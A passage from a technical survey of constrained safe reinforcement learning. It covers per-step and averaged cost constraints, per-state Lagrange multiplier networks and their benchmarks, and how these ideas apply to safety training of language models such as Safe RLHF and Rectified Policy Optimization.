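Neither term on the right can be negative, so F(x) = 0 requires both c(x) = 0 and F(x′) = 0. Applying the equation again at x′ and each later state shows that F is 0 in every state the agent reaches. Safety from the start therefore implies safety from each later state, which a positive budget doesn't guarantee. Zhang and colleagues use this to turn their per-step constraint into a budget of 0 on start states alone.

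Yang and colleagues discuss two alternatives in their tutorial on feasibility. One is γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. The other is the worst violation at any future step, which satisfies

F(x) = max{h(x), F(x′)},

where h measures how far the current state is on the wrong side of the safety limit. Suppose that one car will run 2 metres past an obstacle after three steps, and that another will stop 4 metres short. With γ = 0.9, γ^N is 0.73 for the first car and 0 for the second, while the worst violation is 2 and −4. The worst violation also measures the margin of safety. This is useful when a neural network estimates F, since a small error around −4 doesn't change the verdict but a small error around 0 can.

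A check that covers only a fixed number of future steps can miss a crash that is already unavoidable. The braking car described earlier needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If it is travelling at that speed with an obstacle 3 metres away, it won't crash within the next tenth of a second, but it can't stop in time. Yang and colleagues distinguish *initial* feasibility, which means that some policy passes the check now, from *endless* feasibility, which means that as long as the agent follows policies that pass, it will always have one available. They prove that weakening a check that is already weaker than the full per-step constraint can only enlarge the initially feasible region and shrink the endlessly feasible one. With a feasibility function as the check, the two regions are the same.

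### Why dynamic programming works for the per-step constraint

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a form of policy iteration for this constraint. It computes the current policy's reward value and feasibility function F, then uses these to find the region where the policy is safe. Inside that region, it seeks higher reward using only actions that keep the agent there. Outside, it reduces F. They prove that the safe region never shrinks, that reward inside it never falls, and that both converge to the optimum.

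The method can't oscillate as the example of L and R does, because repeating a risk-free action adds no risk. If an action leads to a state from which the current policy is safe, the agent can adopt that action permanently and stay inside the safe region.

The same property removes the conflict between starting in a state and arriving in it. In *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026), every feasible state has at least one safe action, and any safe action keeps the next state safe. Which actions are safe depends only on the state, not on μ, the agent's route or the cost it has accumulated. Deleting the unsafe actions from every feasible state leaves an ordinary MDP, which has a uniformly optimal policy for all feasible starts when there are finitely many states and actions. An agent in Haviv's state y would have the same permitted actions whether it started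 there or came from x.

The start-state distribution can still matter if some starts are infeasible and the same policy must also act from them. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) have the agent maximise reward under the constraint from feasible starts and minimise the worst violation from the others. This also covers infeasible starts, for which the every-start rule of Ma and colleagues sets no limit.

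Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, use the same division to train policies from recorded data. They set h to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones, and estimate the worst violation with a discounted equation:

F(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), F(x′)}.

Discounting makes F easier to compute but no longer exact. If a violation is certain to happen in N steps, this equation gives F = 26γ^N − 1, while the exact value is 25. With γ = 0.99, this discounted value is negative once N reaches 325, so the method would classify the state as feasible. Keswani and colleagues note that the discounted solution approaches the exact one as γ approaches 1.

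### What the per-step constraint gives up

All the arguments above for the worst-violation function assume that each action has one certain result, as do both papers by Yang and colleagues and the one by Yu and colleagues. When results are random, the per-step constraint rules out every policy that has a positive probability of reaching an unsafe state, however small. If a gust of wind can push a drone into a wall with probability 0.001 at each step wherever it flies, no policy satisfies the constraint. The drone's probability of avoiding the wall is 37% over 1,000 steps and 0 over an unlimited horizon.

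The constraint also doesn't distinguish between policies when none is perfectly safe. In the example of Lee and colleagues, L and R can both lead to failure from s₁, so both violate the constraint and have the same worst possible outcome. But the probability of failure is 0.89 under L and 0.59 under R. An all-state constraint with a threshold of 0.6 would permit R and exclude L.

Costs that build up gradually are less of a problem. Yu and colleagues point out that the per-step constraint can also express a cumulative budget if the state includes the remaining budget, which must never fall below 0. This limits the total cost of every episode, which an all-state constraint doesn't do. But it doesn't let the agent accept a small probability of exceeding the budget.

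To allow a small risk, a designer can limit the probability of entering an unsafe state at any time in the episode, as Mestres and colleagues do. Wachi and colleagues describe a common approach that is easier to handle, which is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than this expected number, so an undiscounted budget of 0.05 ensures that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation. The budget can be much stricter than necessary. If one flight in a hundred leaves the safe area and stays outside for 100 steps, the probability of a violation is 1%, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 1, twenty times the budget.

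## Learning a separate penalty for each state

With only a few start states, an operator can solve a separate constrained problem for each, with its own Lagrange multiplier. But a car's speed and distance to an obstacle vary continuously, so it has infinitely many possible start states and would need infinitely many multipliers. Methods based on neural networks instead learn the multiplier as a function λ(s), which takes a state and returns the penalty per unit of cost there. One network learns this function while another learns the policy.

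Ma and colleagues did this in 2021 for the every-start constraint, limited to feasible starts. They call their algorithm Feasible Actor-Critic.

### From a list of multipliers to a function

The usual Lagrangian for this constraint would add up λ(s)(V_c(s) − d) over all feasible starts. But nobody knows before training which starts are feasible, and a program can only sample from a continuous set. Ma and colleagues therefore use the average over μ of

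−V_r(s) + λ(s)(V_c(s) − d).

Training adjusts the policy to lower this average and adjusts λ to raise it. Averaging in effect multiplies each start state's constraint by that state's probability, which gives μ(s)(V_c(s) − d) ≤ 0. When μ(s) > 0, this is equivalent to V_c(s) ≤ d.

The multiplier needed to enforce the constraint can still depend on μ. Take the earlier example of the delivery robot with a budget of 1 and a corridor where going fast brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Suppose now that there is no extra job, and that getting to the corridor costs 0.5 from the gate and nothing from the depot. A memoryless policy that goes fast with probability q complies from the gate only if q is at most 1/2. If a share w of episodes begins at the gate, the average above is

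−q + wλ(gate)(q − 1/2),

because the depot's multiplier is 0. Going fast every time minimises this as long as wλ(gate) is below 1, so the penalty has no effect until λ(gate) reaches 1/w. That is 10 if one episode in ten begins at the gate, and 1,000 if one in a thousand does. λ(gate) also grows only when training samples the gate. If the program stores a separate number for each state, a start that is 100 times rarer needs about 10,000 times as many samples before the robot slows down.

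### The training loop

An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) together with networks that estimate its future reward and cost (the critics). Feasible Actor-Critic adds the multiplier network. The program stores each step the agent takes in a replay buffer, which holds up to 500,000 steps. It then draws 256 stored steps at random and uses them to update the networks.

The critics move towards the observed reward or cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The policy moves towards actions with a lower value of

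−(estimated reward) + λ(s) × (estimated cost),

with a bonus for randomness. The multiplier network raises λ(s) where the estimated cost exceeds d and lowers it where the cost is below d. Multipliers change more slowly than the policy: in the obstacle tasks, the policy changes on every fourth round and the multiplier network on every twelfth. Ma and colleagues also delay training the multiplier network until the cost value gets close to the limit.

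If training succeeds, λ(s) is 0 where the cost value is below d. It can be positive and finite where the cost value equals d, because the constraint limits the reward there. Where no policy can bring the cost value down to d, every update increases λ(s). For example, if the lowest cost value from the gate is 8 and the budget is 3, the excess is at least 5 at every update. The penalty eventually outweighs any reward, which pushes the policy towards the lowest cost it can achieve from that state.

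No multiplier reaches infinity in practice, so Ma and colleagues classify a state as infeasible when λ(s) passes a threshold, which is 2 in their obstacle tasks. They set the threshold by dividing the average size of the reward gradient by the average size of the cost gradient, which is roughly the reward gained per unit of cost in a typical policy change. A feasible state can exceed this threshold if it gains more reward per unit of cost than is typical. In the earlier example, where going fast costs 1 and earns 3 from A but 1 from B, the ratio is 2 if both starts are equally common. With a budget of 0.5 from each start, the correct multiplier for A is 3, so the rule would mark A as infeasible even though going slow there costs nothing.

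A high λ(s) can also mean that training hasn't yet found a good enough policy. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that updating λ(s) slowly helps, because it then reflects the trend over many policies. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead trains a separate network to predict whether a state leads to a violation, with a learning rate between those of the policy and the multiplier. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion-planning method for self-driving cars, still infers feasibility from the multiplier, treating λ(s) as infinite above a set threshold.

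### Where the loop departs from the Lagrangian

The Lagrangian averages over start states, but the program samples states from the replay buffer, which contains every state the agent has visited. Training therefore also penalises states the agent reaches mid-episode, which brings the method closer to an all-state constraint.

The loop also applies each multiplier only to the action the agent takes in that state. In the corridor example, λ(gate) affects the robot's action at the gate, where it has no choice, but not its speed in the corridor. The corridor's cost value is at most 1, so λ(corridor) stays at 0 and the robot always goes fast. The gate's cost value is then 1.5, so λ(gate) grows without limit, which wrongly marks the gate as an infeasible start. A neural network might spread some of the gate's penalty to the corridor if the two states look alike, but the method doesn't ensure this.

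This can't happen when the budget is 0 and costs are never negative, because any later state where the agent could still avoid the cost would itself be over budget and receive its own penalty.

### The 2021 experiments

Ma and colleagues compared their algorithm with three methods that use averaged constraints. Two of them, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, learn a single multiplier. The third, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), looks for policy changes that stay within the limit.

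The main test used two simulated robot tasks from Safety Gym. The robot collects rewards in an arena while avoiding obstacles, and each unsafe action has a cost of 1. At most 10% of steps were allowed to be unsafe. Ma and colleagues converted this to a limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 on the discounted cost, assuming that unsafe steps are spread evenly over time. They trained each method with five random seeds, then ran 100 test episodes and counted those in which more than 10% of steps were unsafe.

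| Task and method | Return | Unsafe steps (%) | Test episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button, Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.08 | 6.4 | 3 |
| Point-Button, TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.76 | 10.5 | 52 |
| Point-Button, PPO-Lagrangian | 20.48 | 11.1 | 66 |
| Point-Button, CPO | 25.67 | 13.2 | 73 |
| Car-Goal, Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.51 | 6.1 | 8 |
| Car-Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.49 | 12.3 | 69 |
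| Car-Goal, PPO-Lagrangian | 10.99 | 9.8 | 47 |
| Car-Goal, CPO | 18.62 | 16.7 | 77 |

Feasible Actor-Critic exceeded the limit in far fewer episodes than the other methods in both tasks, but it also had the lowest return. In Car-Goal, its return was about a third lower than that of PPO-Lagrangian, the only averaged method whose mean rate was within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian still exceeded the limit in 47 of 100 episodes.

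Ma and colleagues also plotted the estimated cost values of a batch of states during training in Point-Button. Under TRPO-Lagrangian, the values formed a roughly symmetric hump centred on the limit of 10. The average met the limit, but about half the states exceeded it, as one would expect when a constraint on the average binds.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from λ(s). Feasible Actor-Critic kept its average rate near 6%, well below the allowed rate. Training the averaged methods with a 6% limit would have made the comparison fairer. Feasible Actor-Critic also reuses old steps from its buffer, while the other three algorithms learn only from fresh ones.

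The same difference makes it harder to interpret the results on three walking tasks with a speed limit of 1.5. Feasible Actor-Critic earned 1,318, 1,651 and 2,121, compared with 1,303, 1,483 and 2,017 for the best averaged method on each task. Its mean speed stayed within the limit on all three, but the averaged methods that earned 1,483 and 2,017 broke it, with mean speeds of 1.67 and 1.52.

In *SafeRL-Kit*, a separate group (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared a single multiplier with a multiplier network on two simulated driving tasks, using the same base learning method for both. In MetaDrive, where a car has to avoid traffic and stay on the road, the network reduced the mean cost per episode from 9.23 to 3.29, but the success rate fell from 0.74 to 0.68. In a simpler task with a speed limit, the network had no safety advantage. Its cost was 7.83, against 7.28 for the single multiplier.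 The results also depended heavily on how fast the multipliers learned, especially for the network.

*SafeRL-Kit* proposes a simpler alternative that applies a fixed penalty κ to each unit of cost *above* the limit, so there is no multiplier to learn. With κ = 5, it had a cost of 4.29 and a success rate of 0.73 in MetaDrive, arguably the best balance of all the methods tested. In theory, this gives the same solution as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as every correct multiplier, so the κ needed depends on μ. In the corridor example, with penalties averaged over starts, κ has to be at least 1/w, so 5 is too small if fewer than one episode in five begins at the gate. No κ is large enough to enforce the limit from an infeasible start.

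### Penalising the worst violation

In their reachability method, Yu and colleagues replace the cost value in the multiplier term with the worst violation at any future step. This removes the difficulty in the corridor example, because a later state is either safe or unsafe under the policy, whichever start led to it. To keep λ(s) from growing forever at infeasible states, they cap it at a large number. They prove that the solution approaches the intended one as the cap rises.

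Yu and colleagues' convergence proof assumes finitely many states and requires the critics to learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. Even under these conditions, it guarantees only a local optimum. The experiments use continuous states and neural networks, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge don't meet the proof's conditions.

They also show that if the possible start states include every feasible state, any policy that meets the constraint is safe when started anywhere in the largest possible region. Otherwise, the policy may be unsafe when started in feasible states that were never used as starts in training.

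Yu and colleagues therefore trained a simulated quadrotor from a wide range of starting positions, speeds and tilts. It had to follow a circle while staying between altitudes of 0.5 and 1.5, but training starts ranged from 0.25 to 1.75, so some already violated the limit. The final policy tracked the circle closely and never left the altitude band. A method with a single multiplier and one with a fixed penalty earned more reward but broke the altitude limit. However, the test used only four starts, all at rest and all safe if the quadrotor hovered. Two were close to the edge of the band, at altitudes of 0.53 and 1.47, but none had the speed or tilt that makes a start difficult.

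### Why multiplier networks oscillate

Even a single multiplier can make the policy swing between breaking the limit and being too cautious. Zhang and colleagues (2026), who aimed to stabilise multiplier networks, explain why using a network makes these swings worse.

Raising λ near a hazard also raises it in nearby safe states. Once the policy learns to avoid a hazard, new data no longer includes it, so later updates to the network can erase its penalty. The policy may then return to the hazard, and the cycle starts again.

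Gradient updates also distort the intended change in λ. Suppose a network has a single weight v, with λ = v in one state and λ = 2v in another. A violation in the second state changes v twice as much as the same violation in the first. Because λ is 2v in the second state, λ changes four times as much there.

### A quadratic penalty and a regression target

Let F(x) be the expected discounted number of unsafe steps from state x, which has to be 0 under the per-step constraint. Zhang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty with strength ρ, so that the policy faces an effective price of

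max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

for each further unit of F. If λ is 0.4, ρ is 2 and F rises to 0.3, the price rises to 1 at once, before the multiplier network has changed at all. When F returns to 0, so does the surcharge.

The quadratic term also breaks the tie between policies at the correct multiplier in the left-right example. With γ = 0, β = 3/4 and F as the cost relative to the budget, it adds ρF²/2 near the budget. This is smallest at F = 0, which corresponds to the best compliant policy, the one that stays with probability 2/3.

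To update the multipliers, the program first computes the value each one ought to have next,

target = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

and then trains the network to match these targets, as in ordinary regression. In the experiments this happens after every 200 policy updates, with five small steps each time. If the overall violation is still above 1/ρ, the program raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

F is never negative, so with a limit of exactly 0, no target could be lower than the current λ and penalties could only rise. In practice, Zhang and colleagues allow F to be as high as 0.1 to keep policies from becoming too cautious. This tolerance weakens the per-step constraint. With their discount factor of 0.99, a single unsafe step that is certain to happen 230 steps from now adds less than 0.1 to F, so it is allowed.

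### What the convergence theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution of the dual problem, and that any limit of the policy sequence is optimal for the constrained problem. They assume that the networks can represent the multipliers exactly, that each policy update finds the true minimum, and that, for every state, reward is concave in the policy and F is convex in it.

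The last requirement, convexity, is strong, and cost values fail it even in the left-right example with γ = 1/4. From L, the cost value is 2/3 if the agent always moves and 0 if it always stays, but 0.38 if it stays half the time, which is more than the midpoint of 0.33. For constraints on an average, the usual remedy is to work with visit counts, because the objective and constraints are linear in them. Zhang and colleagues say this is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints, so they assume convexity instead. The theorem therefore explains why the method might work, but it doesn't cover the neural networks in the experiments.

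### The 2026 benchmark

The experiments cover eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds and four million steps for each. Zhang and colleagues built their method and the other multiplier methods, including a version of Feasible Actor-Critic, on the same base algorithm, which removes the main confounder of the 2021 comparison.

They report learning curves and normalised plots rather than a table of scores. Averaged over the last tenth of training and across all tasks, the new method had the highest normalised return at a low cost, and its results varied less between tasks. In the Button tasks, the single multiplier led to severe violations, while the 2021 multiplier network produced overly cautious policies with lower reward. *SafeRL-Kit* found a similar trade-off in MetaDrive. Oscillation increased when ordinary gradient updates replaced the regression step,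 so the quadratic penalty alone doesn't account for the improvement.

### Starts that training rarely reaches

All these methods learn λ(s) from sampled states, so the probability of a start determines how often the program sees it in training.

Ma and colleagues use episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a buffer of 500,000 steps, so a full buffer holds about 500 full-length episodes. If one episode in a thousand begins in some hazardous state, the buffer contains no such start about 61% of the time. When it contains one, only about one in 2,000 batches of 256 steps includes it. The network's output for that state and the critics' cost estimates are therefore learned mostly from other states. This may work well if similar states are common, but there is no reason to trust it for a start unlike anything in the buffer.

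After training, the agent runs only the policy, so the multiplier network does not affect its actions. Even a correct λ(s) for an unfamiliar state makes no difference unless an operator uses it as a warning.

Zhang and colleagues say that their multipliers generalise well to unseen scenarios, based on maps of λ at different speeds, including extreme speeds that the agent rarely explored in training. As speed increases, λ rises around an obstacle, because the agent needs more room to brake, and falls inside it, because the agent will leave sooner. The 2021 network instead assigns high risk almost everywhere at high speed. The maps are good evidence that the new network learned something about the physics, but they don't test whether the policy stays safe when episodes begin at those speeds. The braking test described earlier did not include Feasible Actor-Critic, only a policy trained with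 an averaged constraint.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, eight algorithms trained under averaged constraints on some simulated diabetes patients often violated safety limits on others. Adding a filter that predicts blood glucose and discourages risky actions increased the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13–14% for the stronger algorithms. The patients differed in their bodies as well as their starting states, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the start distribution.

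The more direct remedy is to change the start states used in training. Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* that sampling all starts evenly isn't enough, because difficult ones need more practice. Always training on the worst start also fails. In the worst case, a car might start on an icy road, going too fast for any driver to stop, and the policy would learn nothing useful from it.

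Their method estimates which starts are feasible while it trains. When outcomes are certain, one safe run proves that a start is feasible, but a crash may just reflect a poor policy. The method therefore trains a classifier on a mixture of starts with a safe run on record and fresh runs of the current policy. Suppose the recorded starts have 90% of the weight and a start is equally common in both groups. If the current policy now always crashes from that start, the classifier's ideal estimate is still 0.9. The ideal estimate for an infeasible start is 0, since no run from it is ever safe. A growing multiplier does not distinguish an infeasible start from one where the policy has got worse.

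The program then trains the policy more often from starts where no run has yet been safe and from starts the policy once handled but now fails. In simulations, the resulting policies kept robots safe in over 50% more of the challenging starts than the best existing method did. However, So and colleagues train only for safety, with no reward to balance against it.

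## Safety constraints averaged over prompts in language-model training

Developers also train language models under cost budgets. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a Markov decision process in which the prompt is the start state, each token is an action, and the next state is the text so far plus the new token. The start-state distribution μ is therefore the mix of prompts used in training.

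Every state contains the prompt, so the policy can always use the start state when choosing an action. The delivery robot in the corridor would need extra memory to do this. In principle, a language model's behaviour on one prompt can therefore be independent of its behaviour on any other, but all prompts share one set of network weights, so training on one prompt can change the answers to others.

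### The constraint in Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to score well on the reward model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people rank responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and label each response as harmful or harmless. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and labels. The cost C(x, y) of response y to prompt x is meant to be positive if the response is harmful and negative if it is harmless.

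Dai and colleagues wanted C(x, y) to be at most 0 for every response the model might give to any prompt. They thought this would be difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they relaxed it to

average of C(x, y) over prompts and responses ≤ d.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a similar reason for the same step. The cost arrives with the last token, so the cost value V_c(x) is the expected cost of the responses to prompt x. The constraint is therefore on the average over prompts, Σ μ(x) V_c(x) ≤ d. The budget d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A single Lagrange multiplier λ applied to all prompts and was updated from a running average of the cost.

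On the test prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, but only 2.45% after three rounds of training. They also found the final model more helpful. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues added prompts that researchers had found by attacking the latest model, because it already responded safely to most of the existing safety-related prompts. If the prompt mix had stayed fixed, low costs on the prompts the model already handled safely would have made the budget easier to meet without any improvement on the rest.

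### How harmless answers offset harmful ones

Harmless responses can offset harmful ones under a budget of 0 only because this cost model gives the harmless ones negative costs. They play the same role as the starts in R in the left-right example.

The size of these credits depends little on how much harm they prevent. Because of how the cost model is trained, 1/(1 + e^(−C)) is a rough estimate of the probability that people would label a response with cost C harmful. That probability is 0.7% at a cost of −5 and 0.005% at −10. Both responses are almost certainly harmless, but the second adds 5 more units of credit, enough to offset a response with a cost of 5, which people would label harmful with an estimated probability of 99.3%.

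Peng and colleagues give an example with two prompts, where the model's responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of 0 even though the second response is harmful. If a share w of prompts gets the harmful response, the average cost is 15w − 10. The same model therefore meets the budget up to w = 2/3 but exceeds it at w = 0.7, where the average cost is 0.5.

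We can extend the example to see what training would favour. Suppose that answering an ordinary question always costs −10, and that a share w of prompts are dangerous requests. Refusing one costs −10 and has no reward, while answering it costs 5 and has a reward of 1. If the model answers dangerous requests with probability q, its average cost is

−10 + 15wq.

| Share of dangerous requests | Average cost of always answering them | Best probability of answering, budget 0 |
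|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 5 | 2/3 |

At w = 0.5, the budget doesn't bind, so the best compliant model answers every dangerous request. If w rises to 0.8, that model exceeds the budget. Retraining reduces the share it answers only to 5/6, because refusals also bring credits. Lowering the budget to −3 doesn't help much either, because at w = 0.5 the model is still allowed to answer 14 out of 15 dangerous requests.

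Even the every-start constraint would let the model answer dangerous requests two thirds of the time, because V_c(x) averages over the possible responses to a prompt. The limit has to apply to each response to prevent any response from offsetting another.

Some later methods still constrain average cost over prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets Safe RLHF's constraint. But at w = 0.5 the model that answers every dangerous request actually meets that constraint, so greater confidence wouldn't rule it out. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) generates several responses and picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times its cost. On prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset with harm labels, average cost exceeded the limit when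 λ was below the calibrated value, and a higher λ reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. A different mix of prompts would generally need a different λ.

### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so a harmless response counts as 0, however low its cost. The clipped costs are never negative, so requiring their average to be 0 forces every response to be harmless. In the example, this average is 5wq, so the model must refuse all dangerous requests, whatever their share.

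During training, the program splits each batch of responses by whether their cost is above 0. It optimizes harmless responses for reward alone and harmful ones for reward weighed against λ times the cost. λ grows with the average violation and never falls, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

In 2024, Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. They compared it with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which both limit an average over prompts.

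| Model and method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Harmless according to the cost model (%) | Safe according to GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72 | 59.50 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 |
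| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73 | 24.95 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 |

Llama trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −6.92, far below the budget of 0, but 23% of its responses were still harmful. RePO did better on both models without reducing helpfulness. Its average cost was also lower, though, so Safe RLHF might have closed some of the gap with a stricter budget on average cost.

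GPT-4o judged far fewer responses safe than the cost model did. Most of the prompts in the GPT-4o evaluation came from other datasets, and Peng and colleagues say the cost model may be inaccurate on those. The difference could therefore come from harder prompts, errors in the cost model, or a stricter judge.

In another experiment, they chose three sets of training prompts on which the original Alpaca-7B's average cost was above, near and below the limit. Whether the model met the constraint therefore depended on the start distribution. On the set where its average cost was below the limit, nearly half its responses were harmful, and training with Safe RLHF did not make it safer.

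### Limiting the tail or the failure rate

Several methods control the worst responses without requiring every response to be harmless. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare a new model's whole cost distribution with a reference model's. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest and compare them rank by rank. At the ranks where the new model has the lower cost, the differences must add up to an average of at least 10. The ranks can be weighted so that the highest costs count more, or so that only the tail counts.

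With equal weights, lower costs on harmless responses can still offset high costs on harmful ones. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a cost of −5 and the other half have a cost of 5. A new model that lowers the cost of the first half to −25 and leaves the harmful half unchanged meets the requirement. The constraint also does not count any ranks where the new model is worse, and the paper's guarantee of lower risk applies in full only if there are no such ranks.

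The results fit this analysis. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and gave Safe RLHF a comparable budget of −10. The cost model classified 93% of responses as harmless under Safe RLHF, 92% under equal weights and 97% under the tail weights. The tail-weighted model was less helpful than the Safe RLHF model and had a higher average cost, but its tail was safer. A model trained with weights that rose exponentially with rank reached 96% and was about as helpful as the Safe RLHF model.

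The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that none of the models had trained on. GPT-4o-mini rated the exponential version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28% of comparisons and more harmful in 20%, with ties in the rest. For the tail version, the figures were 29% and 25%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

A limit on the tail of the cost distribution still depends on the prompt mix. For example, if the 5% of responses with the highest costs must have an average cost of at most 0, a fifth of them can each have a cost of 5 as long as the rest each have a cost of −1.25.

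Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how often a model gets worse when developers train it for a new task. For each of 5,000 safety prompts, they measure how much less likely the model has become to give the desired safe answer, using the drop in log-probability. At most 5% of prompts may have a drop of more than 0.1. Gradient methods can't work with a count like this, so they enforce a stricter condition. With the settings in their experiments, it simplifies to

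average of max(drop, 0) ≤ 0.005.

If more than 5% of prompts had drops above 0.1, this average would exceed 0.005. As in RePO, clipping at 0 prevents an improvement on one prompt from offsetting a loss on another. But the permitted failures could all involve the same kind of harm.

In the main test, half of the new training examples were harmful. The loss of usefulness varied by task, as these results for Qwen 3.5 4B show.

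| Task and training method | Harmful responses (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment, ordinary training | 54.6 | 97.3 |
| Judging sentiment, limited failures | 34.0 | 95.7 |
| School mathematics, ordinary training | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| School mathematics, limited failures | 36.0 | 26.7 |

A constraint that only stops a model from becoming less safe leaves in place any harmful behaviour it already has. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 79% of the test prompts before it was trained on sentiment and 78% afterwards. Entesari and Fazlyab compared their method with seven other defences, but not with a version of their own that limits the average drop in safety, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the form of the constraint.

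### A multiplier for each training prompt

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives every training example its own multiplier. In its safety task, the probability of a refusal must be above a threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another threshold for every safe one. Within these limits, the model should stay as close as possible to a helpful reference model. Because the training set is finite, the method can store the multipliers in a list, which avoids the interference between neighbouring states that makes multiplier networks oscillate. The language model still shares its weights across prompts.

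The resulting 7-billion-parameter model refused 100% of unsafe prompts held out from training. Its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%, compared with 9% for averaged constraints and other baselines at the same refusal rate. Among the worst 5% of test cases, the average violation was 0.09 with separate multipliers and 0.31 with an averaged constraint.

Hounie and colleagues also tested whether a stricter averaged limit would work as well as separate multipliers, a comparison missing from the main RePO results. On another dataset, tightening the averaged limit raised the share of harmless responses from 53% to 78% but moved the model much further from the helpful reference. With separate multipliers, 96% of responses were harmless, and the model stayed closer to the reference than with either averaged limit. When the task was ranking passages of text, tightening the averaged limit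 left the largest violations almost unchanged.

A stricter constraint can't improve the optimum, so the versions with an averaged constraint must have failed to reach their own optimum, perhaps because a single multiplier penalises easy prompts more than necessary.

Some limits may be too strict for some prompts, so a variant of the method can relax them, with a penalty of β times the average squared relaxation. With β = 20, the share of harmless responses fell from 96% to 77%, and with β = 10 it fell to 60%, while the model moved closer to the reference. Because the penalty is averaged over prompts, relaxing the limit for a rare prompt adds little to it, so the prompt mix can again affect the result.

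*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) avoids retraining. It adds the remaining safety budget to the state and updates it as the model generates each token, as in the earlier recursion for limits that hold with probability one. The budget applies to each response separately, so a safe answer to one prompt can't offset a harmful answer to another.

### Start states that no one can list

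A designer can check both of the delivery robot's possible starts, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10^90 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. In these training methods, "every prompt" can only mean every prompt in the dataset. All other prompts have probability zero, so the constraint sets no limit on them, and safety on those prompts depends on how well the model generalises. Hounie and colleagues report a perfect refusal rate on held-out prompts, which is encouraging, but those prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts.

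Users also choose their prompts, and some look for ones that produce harmful answers. A prompt that works can spread quickly, so a start state may become common because its cost is high. Some of the earlier bounds assume that no start state will become more than, say, twice as likely, which is risky in this setting. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) points out that standard RLHF uses static data collected under controlled conditions, and mentions recent methods designed for shifts in prompts and preferences. Developers of these methods still have to decide which shifts to prepare for.

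Most prompts are probably feasible, because a model can refuse any request, whereas a car that starts too close to an obstacle can't avoid hitting it. But feasibility depends on the cost model, which might give even a refusal a positive cost for some prompts. No one can check this for every prompt. If training keeps failing on a prompt, the prompt may be infeasible, the policy may need more training, or the cost model may be wrong.

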